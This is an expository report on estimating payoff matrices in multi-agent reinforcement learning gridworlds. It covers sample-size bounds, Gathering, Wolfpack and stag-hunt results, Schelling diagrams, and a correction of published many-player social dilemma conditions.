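Researchers introduced the bootstrap to empirical games in 2014 to measure regret, the most a player could gain by deviating from a candidate equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues illustrate it with a small auction game, using 20 simulated plays per cell. They found the equilibrium of the estimated game and resampled the data 50 times. Across the resamples, the equilibrium's regret averaged 0.24, with a 95th percentile of 0.72. The game was simple enough to solve exactly, and the true regret was 0.01. The bootstrap therefore overestimated regret in this example, although the 2014 work found that it was often well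 calibrated.

The Python package gameanalysis can bootstrap any numeric function of a sampled game, which could include greed and fear.

A bootstrap covers only the variation that it resamples. If researchers resample episodes from five training runs, the interval applies only to those five runs. For an interval that applies to new runs, they have to resample whole runs, keeping all of each run's episodes. With only five runs per cell, even this interval tends to be too narrow, because the bootstrap understates the standard error by about a tenth.

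### Sample-size bounds

Researchers can use bounds to calculate in advance how many episodes will guarantee a given accuracy. Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove that if every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value, a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the true game, meaning that no player can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. The factor of two arises because the estimates may overstate the payoff from staying by up to ε and understate the payoff from switching by up to ε.

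If the estimates of T and R are each within ε of their true values, the estimate of greed is within 2ε. Researchers who estimate greed at 4 apples can therefore be sure of its sign if each payoff estimate is off by less than 2 apples.

To find out how many episodes this takes, researchers can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded observations is likely to stray from its true mean. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Bounds and dynamics for empirical game theoretic analysis*, developed the approach further. In the form that Wellman and colleagues give, the number of episodes per cell must be at least

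n = c² × ln(2g/δ) / (2ε²),

where c is the range of possible returns, g is the number of payoffs to estimate, and δ is the accepted chance that any of them is off by more than ε. If returns in the orchard lie between 0 and 100 apples, there are four payoffs, δ is 0.05 and ε is 2, then n is 6,344. The earlier calculation asked for 193.

The gap is partly because the bound covers all four payoffs at once, whereas the 193 episodes were for greed alone. The bound also uses only the range of returns, so it must allow for the worst case, in which every return is either 0 or 100. Bennett's inequality also uses the variance. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, found that variance-sensitive bounds gave the same guarantees with far fewer samples across a wide range of games. In the orchard, where the variance is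 20², Bennett's inequality reduces the requirement to 1,185 episodes if the researchers know the variance or a safe upper limit on it.

Both bounds are conservative. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) found that its estimates were accurate more often than the theory predicted. In the auction example, Bennett's inequality guaranteed only that every estimated payoff was within about 5.63 of its true value, which limits regret to about 11.3. The bootstrap put the 95 per cent level of regret at 0.72.

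With modest data, a guarantee can be too loose to show much about how strong a strategy is. The 2018 paper applies Hoeffding's inequality to games between three versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with 63, 65 and 133 games recorded for the three pairings. With a probability of at least 0.78, every estimated win rate was within 0.15 of the true one. The version that looked strongest was therefore an approximate equilibrium choice, but a player might still gain up to 30 percentage points in win rate by switching to another version.

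The formulas also require independent samples. If researchers want a guarantee about future training runs and play one episode with each, n is the number of runs, and they would have to train well over a thousand per cell. For most gridworld experiments, an interval based on a few dozen runs is more realistic.

### Getting more from each episode

Researchers can sometimes reduce the noise instead of playing more episodes. One way is to use a control variate, which adjusts returns for luck that can be measured. Wellman and colleagues describe using one in a simulated computer market, where a single sample took seven hours of processor time and consumer demand varied widely. Adjusting for demand cut the amount of simulation needed by up to half. In the orchard, the number of apples at the start could be used the same way if it varied at random. The number that grow back would not work, because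 it depends on how the agents harvest.

Researchers can also decide where to play more episodes as results come in. If fear is clearly positive after 200 rounds but greed is still close to zero, extra episodes between two defectors add little, so it is better to play more of the match-ups used to estimate T and R. More elaborate methods stop sampling a combination of strategies once its payoff estimates are accurate enough or it is very unlikely to be an equilibrium.

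### What studies report

Statistical tools for empirical games are well developed, but Wellman and colleagues note that many methods in the field still treat the estimated game as exact, which can produce equilibria that don't exist. In one of their experiments, they simulated 100 random auction games. Many of the approximate equilibria they found with 100 samples per combination of strategies were false, and these gradually disappeared as the number of samples rose to 1,000. In the orchard, wrongly estimating greed as negative would make mutual cooperation look like an equilibrium.

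Gridworld studies usually report average returns, or plot each matrix as a point on the fear and greed plane, and give some indication of how many times they repeated the game. They seldom give an uncertainty interval for greed or fear. Leibo and colleagues do not say how many episodes or training runs they used.

When a study reports how many repetitions it used, it matters whether they were episodes or training runs. Willis and colleagues played 225 episodes for each group composition. That would be just enough to determine the sign of greed in the orchard example if returns varied only between episodes, but it would not measure how much the policies differed between training runs. OpenSocialJax used three seeds per mixture, but these were new episodes with the same language model, so adding more would not show how a differently trained model would play.

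## What did the method show in the two-player games Gathering and Wolfpack?

Leibo and colleagues ran three experiments on Gathering and Wolfpack. In the first two, they changed each game's settings, watched how the agents' behaviour changed, and estimated payoff matrices. In the third, they changed the agents. They found Prisoner's Dilemmas in both games, but larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

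### Scarce apples and long removals

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. A picked apple grows back after a fixed number of steps, regardless of how many apples are nearby, so the agents cannot wipe out the supply as they can in the orchard. (*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses the name "Gathering" for the orchard game of Perolat and colleagues.) Each agent can fire a straight beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. A hit itself gives neither agent any reward or penalty, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

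Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple takes to regrow and how long a removed agent stays out. Slow regrowth makes apples scarce. A long removal makes a successful attack more valuable because the attacker harvests alone for longer.

Each agent saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and chose its moves with a deep Q-network. This neural network takes in what the agent sees and estimates, for each action, the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and the actions with the highest estimates afterwards. Each agent moved entirely at random at first, and the share of random moves fell to one in ten over training. The rest of the time, it took the action with the highest estimate.

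After each step, the learning rule adjusts the estimate Q(o, a) for the observation o and the action a:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + η × [ r + γ × max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ].

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is what the agent sees next, the maximum is over its next actions a′, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Picking an apple brings an immediate reward of 1, so the estimate for that action rises quickly. Firing brings a reward of 0, so its estimate can rise only after the agent has learned high estimates for the situations that follow, such as a map with no rival on it.

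The two agents learned separately. Each treated the other as part of the environment and did not model how the other was learning. They trained for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when removals were long. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted, and when an agent's beam use did change later, it almost always increased. This fits a general pattern that *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) describes in such simulations. Agents first have to learn how to find and eat food, and competition for it becomes their main problem only once they can all do that.

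### The matrices in Gathering

Beam use shows that the agents fought, but not whether fighting raised an agent's own reward or how much it lowered the pair's total. To measure those effects, Leibo and colleagues needed a payoff matrix. They took the two sets of policies described earlier, cooperators from the mild environments and defectors from the harsh ones, and played them against each other at every combination of regrowth and removal time they tested.

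The policies therefore often played in conditions they had not trained in. A defector that had learned to shoot in a scarce environment might be put into a plentiful one and keep shooting, even though an agent trained there might never have started. The matrix for a setting gives the payoffs when two existing ways of playing are used there, which may differ from how agents trained in that setting would play.

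Some of the matrices met the four inequalities, and most of those were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear. Greed arises because an agent that removes its rival can collect all the apples. Fear arises because a cooperator facing a defector never shoots back, so it gets no time alone with the apples. Two defectors typically take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone, which is why P is higher than S.

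The matrices that were not dilemmas either had R no higher than P or had neither greed nor fear. A rough calculation shows how each can happen. Suppose an agent can pick at most 300 apples in an episode, because it has to walk between them. Suppose also that a defector facing a cooperator has the map to itself throughout, that two defectors each have it to themselves for half the episode, and that aiming takes no time. The payoffs then depend on how many apples the map can supply (all the numbers are invented):

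| Apples available | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 0 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 150 | No dilemma, since R = P |
| 450 | 225 | 0 | 300 | 150 | 75 | 150 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 600 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 150 | 0 | 150 | Stag Hunt |

With 300 apples, one agent can pick everything the map produces. Removing a rival changes how the apples are divided but not the total, so the agents gain nothing jointly by leaving each other alone. If aiming took some time, P would fall slightly below 150 and the game would narrowly be a Prisoner's Dilemma. With 450 apples, a lone agent leaves some unpicked, so conflict wastes food. With 600, each agent can already eat as fast as it can walk, so it gains nothing by removing the other.

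Leibo and colleagues make the same point about very plentiful apples, which grow back faster than one agent can collect them, so there is no motive to attack. In the invented example, fear remains even then, because defectors keep shooting even without a motive and a cooperator still loses apples as a result. Fear disappears if removals are also very short, since shooting then wastes the attacker's time and barely affects its target. If the attacker collects 20 fewer apples because of the time it wastes, R and S are both 300, T and P are both 280, and greed and fear are both −20.

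The result did not depend entirely on how the 2017 team sorted its policies. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) used a version of Gathering in which apples returned after 40 steps and removals lasted 20. They trained defectors on their own reward alone, and cooperators on their own reward plus half of the other agent's. They also made intermediate policies by taking a weighted average of the two policies' action probabilities at each step. A cooperation degree of 0.3 means a weight of 30 per cent on the cooperator's probabilities and 70 per cent on the defector's.

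Wang and colleagues played policies with different degrees of cooperation against each other. An agent earned more by being less cooperative, whatever its partner's degree of cooperation, but the pair earned more in total when both were more cooperative. They concluded that Gathering is a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma. They tested only one combination of regrowth and removal time, but they used a different learning algorithm and labelling rule, and they also found the conflict between individual and joint reward at degrees of cooperation between the two extremes.

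### Hunting together in Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves chasing a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance of it, the capture radius, receives a reward. A wolf earns a lone reward if it is the only one within the radius, and a larger team reward if both are. In the game's story, a lone wolf risks losing the carcass to scavengers, but two wolves can guard it.

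Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the ratio of the team reward to the lone reward. They measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. This score equals the share of captures with only one wolf present. If that share is 30 per cent, the average is 1.7 and the score is 0.3.

The wolves captured prey together more often when the team reward was larger and when the radius was wider. In some cases, they learned to find each other first and then hunt as a pair. In others, the wolf that found the prey learned to wait beside it until its partner arrived.

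As in Gathering, the cooperators and defectors came from different training conditions. The cooperators were trained with a wide radius and a large team reward, and the defectors with a narrow radius and a small team reward. This time the matrices included all three standard games: Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Leibo and colleagues don't explain how each type arises, but we can infer some possible explanations from the rules. If one wolf charges straight at the prey while its partner makes the effort to stay close, the charging wolf earns the team reward without spending any time waiting, which can create greed. Whether there is fear may depend on how a wolf cooperates. A wolf that goes looking for its partner may be far away when the partner catches the prey, and it then earns nothing. A wolf that waits beside the prey has very little to fear from a defecting partner, because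 it is already within the radius when a lone hunter arrives and earns the team reward anyway.

### Changing the agents

In the third experiment, Leibo and colleagues kept the same games but varied the agents' discount factor, the amount of past experience they learned from, and the size of their networks. They repeated each comparison over a range of apple regrowth times in Gathering, where they measured beam use, and a range of team rewards in Wolfpack, where they measured lone captures.

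| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| More stored experience | Less | Less |
| Larger network | More | Less |

A higher discount factor makes later rewards count for more. In Gathering, that favours attack, because the extra apples come only after the rival has gone. Suppose an agent that lines up two hits misses 3 apples it would have picked about 5 steps from now, but gains 6 apples about 50 steps from now. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss is worth about 2.9 apples and the gain about 3.6, so attacking is worthwhile. With 0.95, the loss is worth about 2.3 and the gain only about 0.5. When apples were very plentiful, agents did not learn to attack even with the higher discount factor.

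In some games, patience helps cooperation, as people often expect. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), agents learned by a simpler form of Q-learning in a game where players have reputations, and a higher discount factor led to markedly more cooperation. This is compatible with the Gathering result because a bad reputation is a later penalty for defecting, which agents that care about the future have more reason to avoid, whereas in Gathering defecting brings a later benefit.

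It is harder to see why patience also led to more lone hunting in Wolfpack. Waiting for a partner delays the reward but makes it larger, so one would expect patient wolves to wait more. Leibo and colleagues offer an explanation only for Gathering.

The second feature was the size of the store of recent experience from which each network learned. The default store held 100,000 steps, or about 100 episodes, and the larger one held a million steps, or about 1,000 episodes. A larger store gives an agent more examples of how the other one behaves. Leibo and colleagues argue that in Gathering this helps an agent more with dodging the beam than with aiming it. In Wolfpack, it gives the wolves more chance to learn to hunt together.

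Only network size had opposite effects in the two games. Agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering and hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) add in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, that agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering at every level of scarcity.

### Aiming is hard in one game, joint hunting in the other

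Leibo and colleagues explain the reversal by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can cooperate by walking to apples and mostly ignoring the other agent, but it must track a moving target, line up with it and hit it twice to defect. In Wolfpack, a wolf can defect by chasing the prey and ignoring its partner, but it must coordinate its movements with its partner's to cooperate. A larger network makes it easier to learn the harder behaviour, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

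The most efficient cooperation in Gathering also takes some coordination, because two peaceful agents waste time if they both head for the same apple. But an agent can do fairly well without coordinating.

Researchers still use Gathering, and some of their design choices support this account. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) studies policies that language models write as code and compares them with simpler players. One of these is a hand-written rule that takes the shortest path to the nearest apple, never fires, and needs no information about the other agents. Another is a Q-learning agent that sees the game through seven hand-picked features. Three describe the apples, and the rest are the direction of the nearest agent, its distance, whether the beam's path is clear, and how many hits the learner itself has taken. These features give the learner much of the information it needs to fight,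 which the 2017 agents had to work out from coloured squares.

If aiming is the harder skill, some of the 2017 cooperators may have been peaceful only because they had not learned to shoot.

Leibo and colleagues conclude that a payoff matrix leaves out something that affects what agents learn. Someone who modelled both Gathering and Wolfpack as Prisoner's Dilemmas would expect a change in the agents to have the same effect in each game. A researcher modelling a real conflict therefore has to decide which gridworld it resembles, as well as what the payoffs are. In a conflict like Gathering, cooperation is the easy default and more capable agents may fight more, whereas in one like Wolfpack, agents act alone by default and more capable agents may cooperate more.

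The 2017 comparison is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it may seem. Although the two games share a type of matrix, their payoffs differ. Two Prisoner's Dilemmas can have very different amounts of greed and fear, and many of the Wolfpack matrices may not have been Prisoner's Dilemmas. The third experiment varied regrowth times and team rewards without matching the payoffs of the two games. Some of the difference in what the agents learned could therefore come from these payoff differences.

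### A closer comparison: stag hunts with the same rewards

Yasir and colleagues' gridworld stag hunts come closer to a fair test because all eight versions had the same rewards. Pairs learned to hunt together at least part of the time in five versions and almost always foraged in the other three. Yasir and colleagues then applied the 2017 method to those three.

The researchers could use their existing foraging agents as defectors, but they had no cooperators, so they trained some in two stages. In the first stage, plants were worth nothing and each step reduced an agent's reward by 0.5, so hunting was the only way to earn a reward. In the second stage, the agents trained in the original game, with plants worth 2 again and no penalty per step. They kept hunting some of the time.

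The team played the two kinds against each other and averaged the rewards over 5,000 episodes per match-up. The table gives the averages over both player positions.

| Starting places | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and stag fixed | 15.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −13.3 | 1.6 |
| Agents random, stag fixed | 10.8 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | −8.9 | 1.4 |
| Agents and stag random | 8.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | −6.5 | 1.5 |

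All three are Stag Hunts. R is well below the 25 that each agent earns from a joint capture, because the hunters often failed to catch the stag together. They did so in between 28 and 58 per cent of episodes, assuming they foraged in all the others. Even so, two hunters earned four to eight times as much as two foragers.

A Stag Hunt has two equilibria, so its matrix alone doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Yasir and colleagues call foraging the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, meaning the safer one, and say their agents settled on it. But in game theory, the risk-dominant choice in a game like this is usually the one with the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to hunt or forage. By that definition, hunting is risk-dominant here. In the least favourable of the three versions, a hunter facing such a partner would average 4.4 and a forager 1.9. Hunting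 becomes the better choice once the partner hunts about one time in five.

The agents therefore missed an option that, by these matrices, even a cautious player should choose. This is probably because the hunters in the table already knew how to hunt, while two untrained agents move more or less at random. They rarely reach a wandering stag at the same moment, and an agent that reaches it alone loses 1, so plants look better at that stage. The team trained agents in these versions for twelve times as long, with many different learning settings, and found no improvement.

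In another experiment, Yasir and colleagues trained a single policy to control both agents and maximise their combined reward. This policy faces no social dilemma, because it doesn't depend on a partner who might not cooperate. It still did poorly in the same three versions. A conflict of interest can't explain that failure, so the separate learners may well have foraged because joint hunting was hard to discover. Someone who saw only their behaviour might have attributed it to fear of an unreliable partner.

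The comparison is incomplete because Yasir and colleagues estimated matrices only for the three versions in which agents foraged. The five versions in which pairs hunted together had the same rewards for hunting and foraging as those three, but trained hunters could have had higher average payoffs in them, since R ranges from 8.4 to 15.3 across the measured versions. Still, it is striking that the agents did not learn to hunt in a game where hunting gave them a much higher payoff.

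### What the matrix is good for

The matrices are still valid, because they measure only what a player would gain or lose by switching between two given kinds of policy. In many settings of Gathering, a player would gain by switching from the peaceful policy to the aggressive one. That incentive exists even if an agent with a small network never learns to aim and so never discovers it.

The results are stronger evidence against another practice, in which a researcher reduces a situation to a matrix game, has simple learners play it, and treats what they learn as a forecast. In a matrix game, cooperating and defecting are equally easy because each is a single action. The simulation therefore cannot represent a situation where one takes millions of steps to learn and the other almost none.

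Hertz and colleagues, who include Leibo, still see uses for both tools. Matrix games describe an incentive compactly, different laboratories can run exactly the same game, and researchers can compare what people do with the best strategy in theory. But matrix games suit what the statistician L. J. Savage called small worlds, where people can consider the consequences of their options before acting. An agent starting training in Gathering does not know that apples are worth eating or that a beam removes a rival, and it has to learn this before it can choose between cooperating and defecting.

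The 2017 summary for general readers suggests thinking of trained agents as approximating *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic models. The paper more cautiously limits its claims to cooperation that arises by habit, without conscious deliberation. The results on network size fit the paper's description better, because a perfectly rational player would aim well if doing so increased its reward, whatever the size of its network.

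Incentives and difficulty are not fully separate, however, because skill affects the payoffs. In Gathering, T, the payoff to a defector against a cooperator, depends on how well the defector shoots. Suppose two cooperators earn 50 apples each, while a defector playing against a cooperator earns 52 with a small network, because it usually misses, and 80 with a large one. Greed rises from 2 to 30 with no change to the map. The larger network may fire more because shooting is easier for it to learn, because shooting earns it more apples, or both.

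The third experiment cannot settle this, because Leibo and colleagues measured how the agents' behavior changed with network size but did not estimate new matrices for each size. They also do not report whether agents fired more in the settings where the matrices showed more greed. That comparison would test how well the matrix predicts learning within a single game, where aiming is about equally hard in every setting.

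## How does a Schelling diagram show the incentives in a larger group?

With two players, four payoffs cover every match-up of cooperators and defectors. A payoff table for five players has 2⁵, or 32, combinations of choices, with a payoff for each player in every combination, for a total of 160 numbers. For the twelve players in the orchard game of Perolat and colleagues, the total is 49,152. Hughes and colleagues considered such a table unwieldy and used a Schelling diagram instead.

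If the players are interchangeable, most of those numbers are redundant, because a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many of the others cooperate. A five-player game then requires ten numbers: the payoffs for cooperating and for defecting when 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 others cooperate. A twelve-player game requires 24.

### Hockey helmets and whaling limits

The diagram is named after the American economist Thomas Schelling. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a magazine report on ice hockey after a player had suffered a serious head injury. Another player admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he didn't wear one because the others didn't. He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, they would all wear them and nobody would mind.

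Schelling studied either-or choices like this one, in which each person's payoff depends on how many others choose each way. In one of his examples, whaling vessels either keep to a limit on their catch or hunt as much as they can. He drew a payoff curve for each choice, with the number of others who show restraint on the horizontal axis.

His many-person version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four conditions. For the whalers, they are:

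1. Every vessel faces the same choice and the same payoffs.
2. Each vessel earns more by ignoring the limit, however many others keep to it.
3. Each vessel earns more, whatever it does itself, when more of the others keep to the limit.
4. There is a smallest number of vessels, greater than one, that earn more by keeping to the limit together than they would if nobody did.

The number in the fourth condition is the smallest coalition size at which members earn more than they would with no coalition. Vessels outside the coalition earn even more than its members.

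Schelling points out that this number can depend on the size of the whole group in different ways. If whalers want to pay for a lighthouse, they need enough contributors to spread the cost, and it doesn't matter how many others use the light for free. But if enough vessels hunt without limit, the vessels that hold back won't gain by it, however many of them there are.

### Drawing the two curves

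In a gridworld, the two choices are a cooperating policy and a defecting policy. For a group of N players, write:

- R_c(k) for the average return of the cooperators when k players in all cooperate
- R_d(k) for the average return of the defectors when k players in all cooperate.

The diagram shows the choice facing one player when n of its co-players cooperate. If the player defects, the number of cooperators stays at n and the player earns R_d(n). If it cooperates, it raises that number to n + 1 and earns R_c(n + 1). Researchers therefore plot R_c(n + 1) and R_d(n) against n, from 0 to N − 1.

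With two players, the four points are the four payoffs of the matrix:

| Cooperating co-players | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | R_c(1) = S | R_d(0) = P |
| n = 1 | R_c(2) = R | R_d(1) = T |

To estimate the curves, researchers play every mixture from no cooperators to N cooperators. A mixture with two cooperators and three defectors provides both R_c(2) and R_d(2). They plot R_c(2) at n = 1, because each cooperator has one cooperating co-player, and R_d(2) at n = 2, because each defector has two.

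### A five-player example

Suppose cooperating costs a player 10 and gives every player 3, including the one that pays. With k cooperators, each cooperator earns 3k − 10 and each defector earns 3k. The diagram then has these values:

| Cooperating co-players, n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, R_c(n + 1) | −7 | −4 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Defect, R_d(n) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

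Defecting pays 7 more at every n, because a player that stops cooperating saves 10 and loses only the 3 it was giving itself.

Greed is the gap R_d(4) − R_c(5) at the right-hand end of the diagram, where everyone else cooperates. Fear is the gap R_d(0) − R_c(1) at the left-hand end, where everyone else defects. Both are 7 here. The only equilibrium is for all five players to defect and earn nothing, although each would earn 5 if they all cooperated.

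The cooperation curve first rises above R_d(0), the return when everyone defects, at n = 3, where a cooperator earns 2. That cooperator has three cooperating co-players, so the smallest coalition whose members do better than they would if everyone defected has four members. Du and colleagues note that a dilemma generally takes more coordination to resolve when this number is larger.

This game is like Schelling's lighthouse. In a group of five or twelve, four cooperators are enough for each of them to do better than if everyone defected, because each contribution is worth 3 to every player regardless of group size. With only three players, full cooperation would leave each of them with −1, so they would do better if they all defected and there would be no dilemma.

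Each curve also has more sampling error at one end. If researchers play 100 episodes of each five-player mixture, R_c(5) is an average of 500 returns (though players in the same episode are not independent). R_c(1) and R_d(4) are averages of only 100 each, because those mixtures have a single cooperator and a single defector, respectively. Fear depends on R_c(1) and greed on R_d(4), so it makes sense to play extra episodes of those two mixtures.

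### Where the group does best

The group's total with k cooperators is

k × R_c(k) + (N − k) × R_d(k).

In the five-player example the total payoff is 5k, so it rises with every cooperator and reaches 25 when all five cooperate. Schelling drew the total or average as a dotted line on his diagrams so that readers could see where it peaks.

Hughes and colleagues also draw a dotted line for the group's average return if the player in question defects. In the five-player example, it would rise from 0 to 4 as n goes from 0 to 4. It would not include full cooperation, because that player is always defecting. The average under full cooperation is 5, which is shown at the right-hand end of the cooperation curve.

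Full cooperation isn't always best for the group. In Schelling's numerical example, a large population's payoffs fit two straight lines. If a share x of the population shows restraint, each restrained person earns 4x − 1 and each of the others earns 8x. Everyone earns 3 if all are restrained. But if one person in eight is unrestrained, those people earn 7 and the rest earn 2.5, for an average of about 3.06.

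People could share that higher average by taking turns, drawing lots or compensating those who hold back. Without such an arrangement, seven in eight people are worse off than if everyone held back. Schelling suggests that smallpox vaccination may have worked this way, since the vaccine carried a risk for each recipient and the last few vaccinations added little protection for everyone else.

### When the curves cross

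In the five-player example, defecting always pays more. In other games the better choice depends on n, and the curves cross. An equilibrium without randomising can then take one of three forms:

- Nobody cooperates. This is an equilibrium if defecting pays at least as much as cooperating at n = 0.
- Everybody cooperates. This is an equilibrium if cooperating pays at least as much at n = N − 1.
- Some number k cooperate and the rest defect. This is an equilibrium if cooperating pays at least as much at n = k − 1 and defecting pays at least as much at n = k.

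The last case involves two values of n because each of the k cooperators has k − 1 cooperating co-players, while each defector has k.

Schelling's example of tow cables has greed but no fear, like Chicken. Carrying a cable in case of a breakdown is worthwhile if no other driver has one, but if almost everyone else does, a driver can rely on them and save the cost. The curves cross in between, and the number of drivers with cables tends to settle near the crossing, because some drivers have a reason to start carrying one when the number is lower and to stop when it is higher.

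Visible weapons can have the opposite pattern. A person may want to be armed if everybody else is, but prefer to go unarmed if the others do. The incentives then include fear but not greed, as in the Stag Hunt, and it is an equilibrium for everyone to be armed or for everyone to be unarmed. This kind of crossing is a tipping point, because each person wants a weapon when fewer people are unarmed than at the crossing, and nobody wants one when more are.

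These accounts assume that people adjust to what others do, but Bischi and Merlone point out that Schelling gives no explicit model of this adjustment. Similarly, a diagram for a gridworld shows which switch would raise an agent's payoff at each n, but not whether learning agents will find the better policy or in what order they will change.

Curves can also cross more than once. Schelling suggests the use of insecticide as an example. A farmer who sprays alone gets little benefit because insects keep arriving from neighbouring land. With moderate use nearby, spraying is worth the money. When nearly everybody sprays, there are too few insects left to justify the cost. Here are invented payoffs for five farmers:

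| Other farmers who spray, n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | −4 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Don't spray | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |

Fear is 4 and greed is 1. In a two-player game, defecting always pays if both are positive. Here it pays only when none or all of the other farmers spray, and there are two equilibria. In one, nobody sprays and everyone earns 0. In the other, four farmers spray and earn 9 each while the fifth earns 11, for a total of 47, close to the 50 they would earn if they all sprayed. A researcher who looked only at greed and fear would miss the second equilibrium.

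### The many-player definition

Hughes and colleagues use these curves to extend the definition of a sequential social dilemma to any number of players. As before, it combines a Markov game with disjoint sets of cooperating and defecting policies. Their paper prints three conditions:

1. R_c(N) > R_d(0). Players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R_c(N) > R_c(0). Players prefer mutual cooperation to being exploited by defectors.
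3. At least one of fear and greed holds. For fear, R_d(i) > R_c(i) when i is sufficiently small. For greed, R_d(i) > R_c(i) when i is sufficiently large.

The verbal descriptions make sense, but the formulas don't quite match them. The paper defines R_c and R_d by the number of cooperators in the whole group, so R_c(0) would be the average return of cooperators in a group without any. And R_d(i) > R_c(i) would compare defectors with cooperators in the same group, which is not the comparison a player faces when deciding whether to switch.

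To see the difference, suppose each player's cooperation still costs 10 but now gives every player 12:

| Cooperating co-players, n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, R_c(n + 1) | 2 | 14 | 26 | 38 | 50 |
| Defect, R_d(n) | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |

A cooperator gets back more than it spends, so at every n a player earns 2 more by cooperating than by defecting. This means there is no greed, fear or dilemma. Yet in any mixed group, defectors earn 10 more than cooperators, because everyone receives the same benefits and only cooperators spend anything. With two cooperators, for example, each cooperator earns 14 and each defector earns 24. If one cooperator switched to defecting, only one would remain, so the player that switched would earn 12, not 24, and be 2 worse off than before.

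If the third condition is read literally, this game has both fear and greed, because R_d(i) is greater than R_c(i) for every i from 1 to 4. The first condition also holds, since 50 is greater than 0. The second has no literal meaning, but it holds if R_c(0) is taken to be the payoff to a lone cooperator, which is 2. The game would therefore count as a social dilemma even though no player could ever gain by defecting.

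The literal reading also goes wrong with two players. The only mixed group has one cooperator and one defector, so the test for greed becomes T > S. In the Stag Hunt from the start of this report, T is 3 and S is 0, so the test wrongly indicates greed. The correct test is T > R, and since R is 4, the game has no greed.

Comparing payoffs within a group shows whether defectors earn more than the cooperators beside them. That would matter if agents copied whoever earned the most. In the second five-player game, such agents would drift towards defection and all end up with nothing. But an agent that learns from its own reward has no such reason to defect.

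### What the formulas were meant to say

The rest of the paper by Hughes and colleagues shows that they intended the right comparison. They say the diagram plots R_c(ℓ + 1) and R_d(ℓ), the two possible payoffs to the last player when ℓ of the others cooperate. In an appendix, they apply the conditions to two-player games, with R_d(1) > R_c(1) for greed in Chicken and R_d(0) > R_c(0) for fear in the Stag Hunt. These are the correct tests, T > R and P > S, if the number in brackets counts cooperating co-players.

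Counting co-players makes the third condition sound and gives R_c(0) a meaning, as the return of a lone cooperator. But R_c(N), which appears in the first two conditions, then becomes impossible, because no player can have N cooperating co-players in a group of N. Mutual cooperation would have to be R_c(N − 1). No single way of counting therefore fits all the printed formulas. If k keeps its original meaning, the number of cooperators in the whole group, the conditions should be:

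1. R_c(N) > R_d(0).
2. R_c(N) > R_c(1).
3. R_d(0) > R_c(1) for fear, or R_d(N − 1) > R_c(N) for greed, or both.

Later papers repeat this mistake. Du and colleagues reprint the conditions word for word, including R_c(0). Kong and colleagues give the same general tests for fear and greed, but for fear in their stag hunt they write R_d(0) > R_c(0), which makes sense only if they are counting co-players. Guo and colleagues also print R_c(0), and they write the cooperation curve as R_c(i) + 1, which adds one point to the return instead of one player to the group. The conclusions in their appendix are based on the correct curves, R_c(x + 1) and R_d(x).

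In the river-cleaning game OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator earns more than it would as a fifth defector, so there is no fear. But it may still earn less than the four defectors, who can eat while it cleans. Someone who compared returns within that group could therefore report fear by mistake.

Even with the formulas corrected, the definition is looser than the two-player one from 2017. It has no counterpart to 2R > T + S, which requires steady cooperation to give a higher payoff than taking turns exploiting each other. With R = 3, S = 1, T = 6 and P = 0, two players who took turns would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. This game meets the looser definition even though it fails the 2017 test, and so does Schelling's example with the average of 3.06. Schelling deliberately left open whether full cooperation must give the highest total, since people in such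 games still end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

### What the curves assume

A Schelling diagram with two curves assumes that every player faces the same payoffs. Du and colleagues note that agents often differ in their rewards, available actions or observations. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore draws separate curves for each player in two-player games with unequal payoffs. It treats greed as present only if both players would gain by exploiting a cooperator, and fear as present only if both would lose by being exploited.

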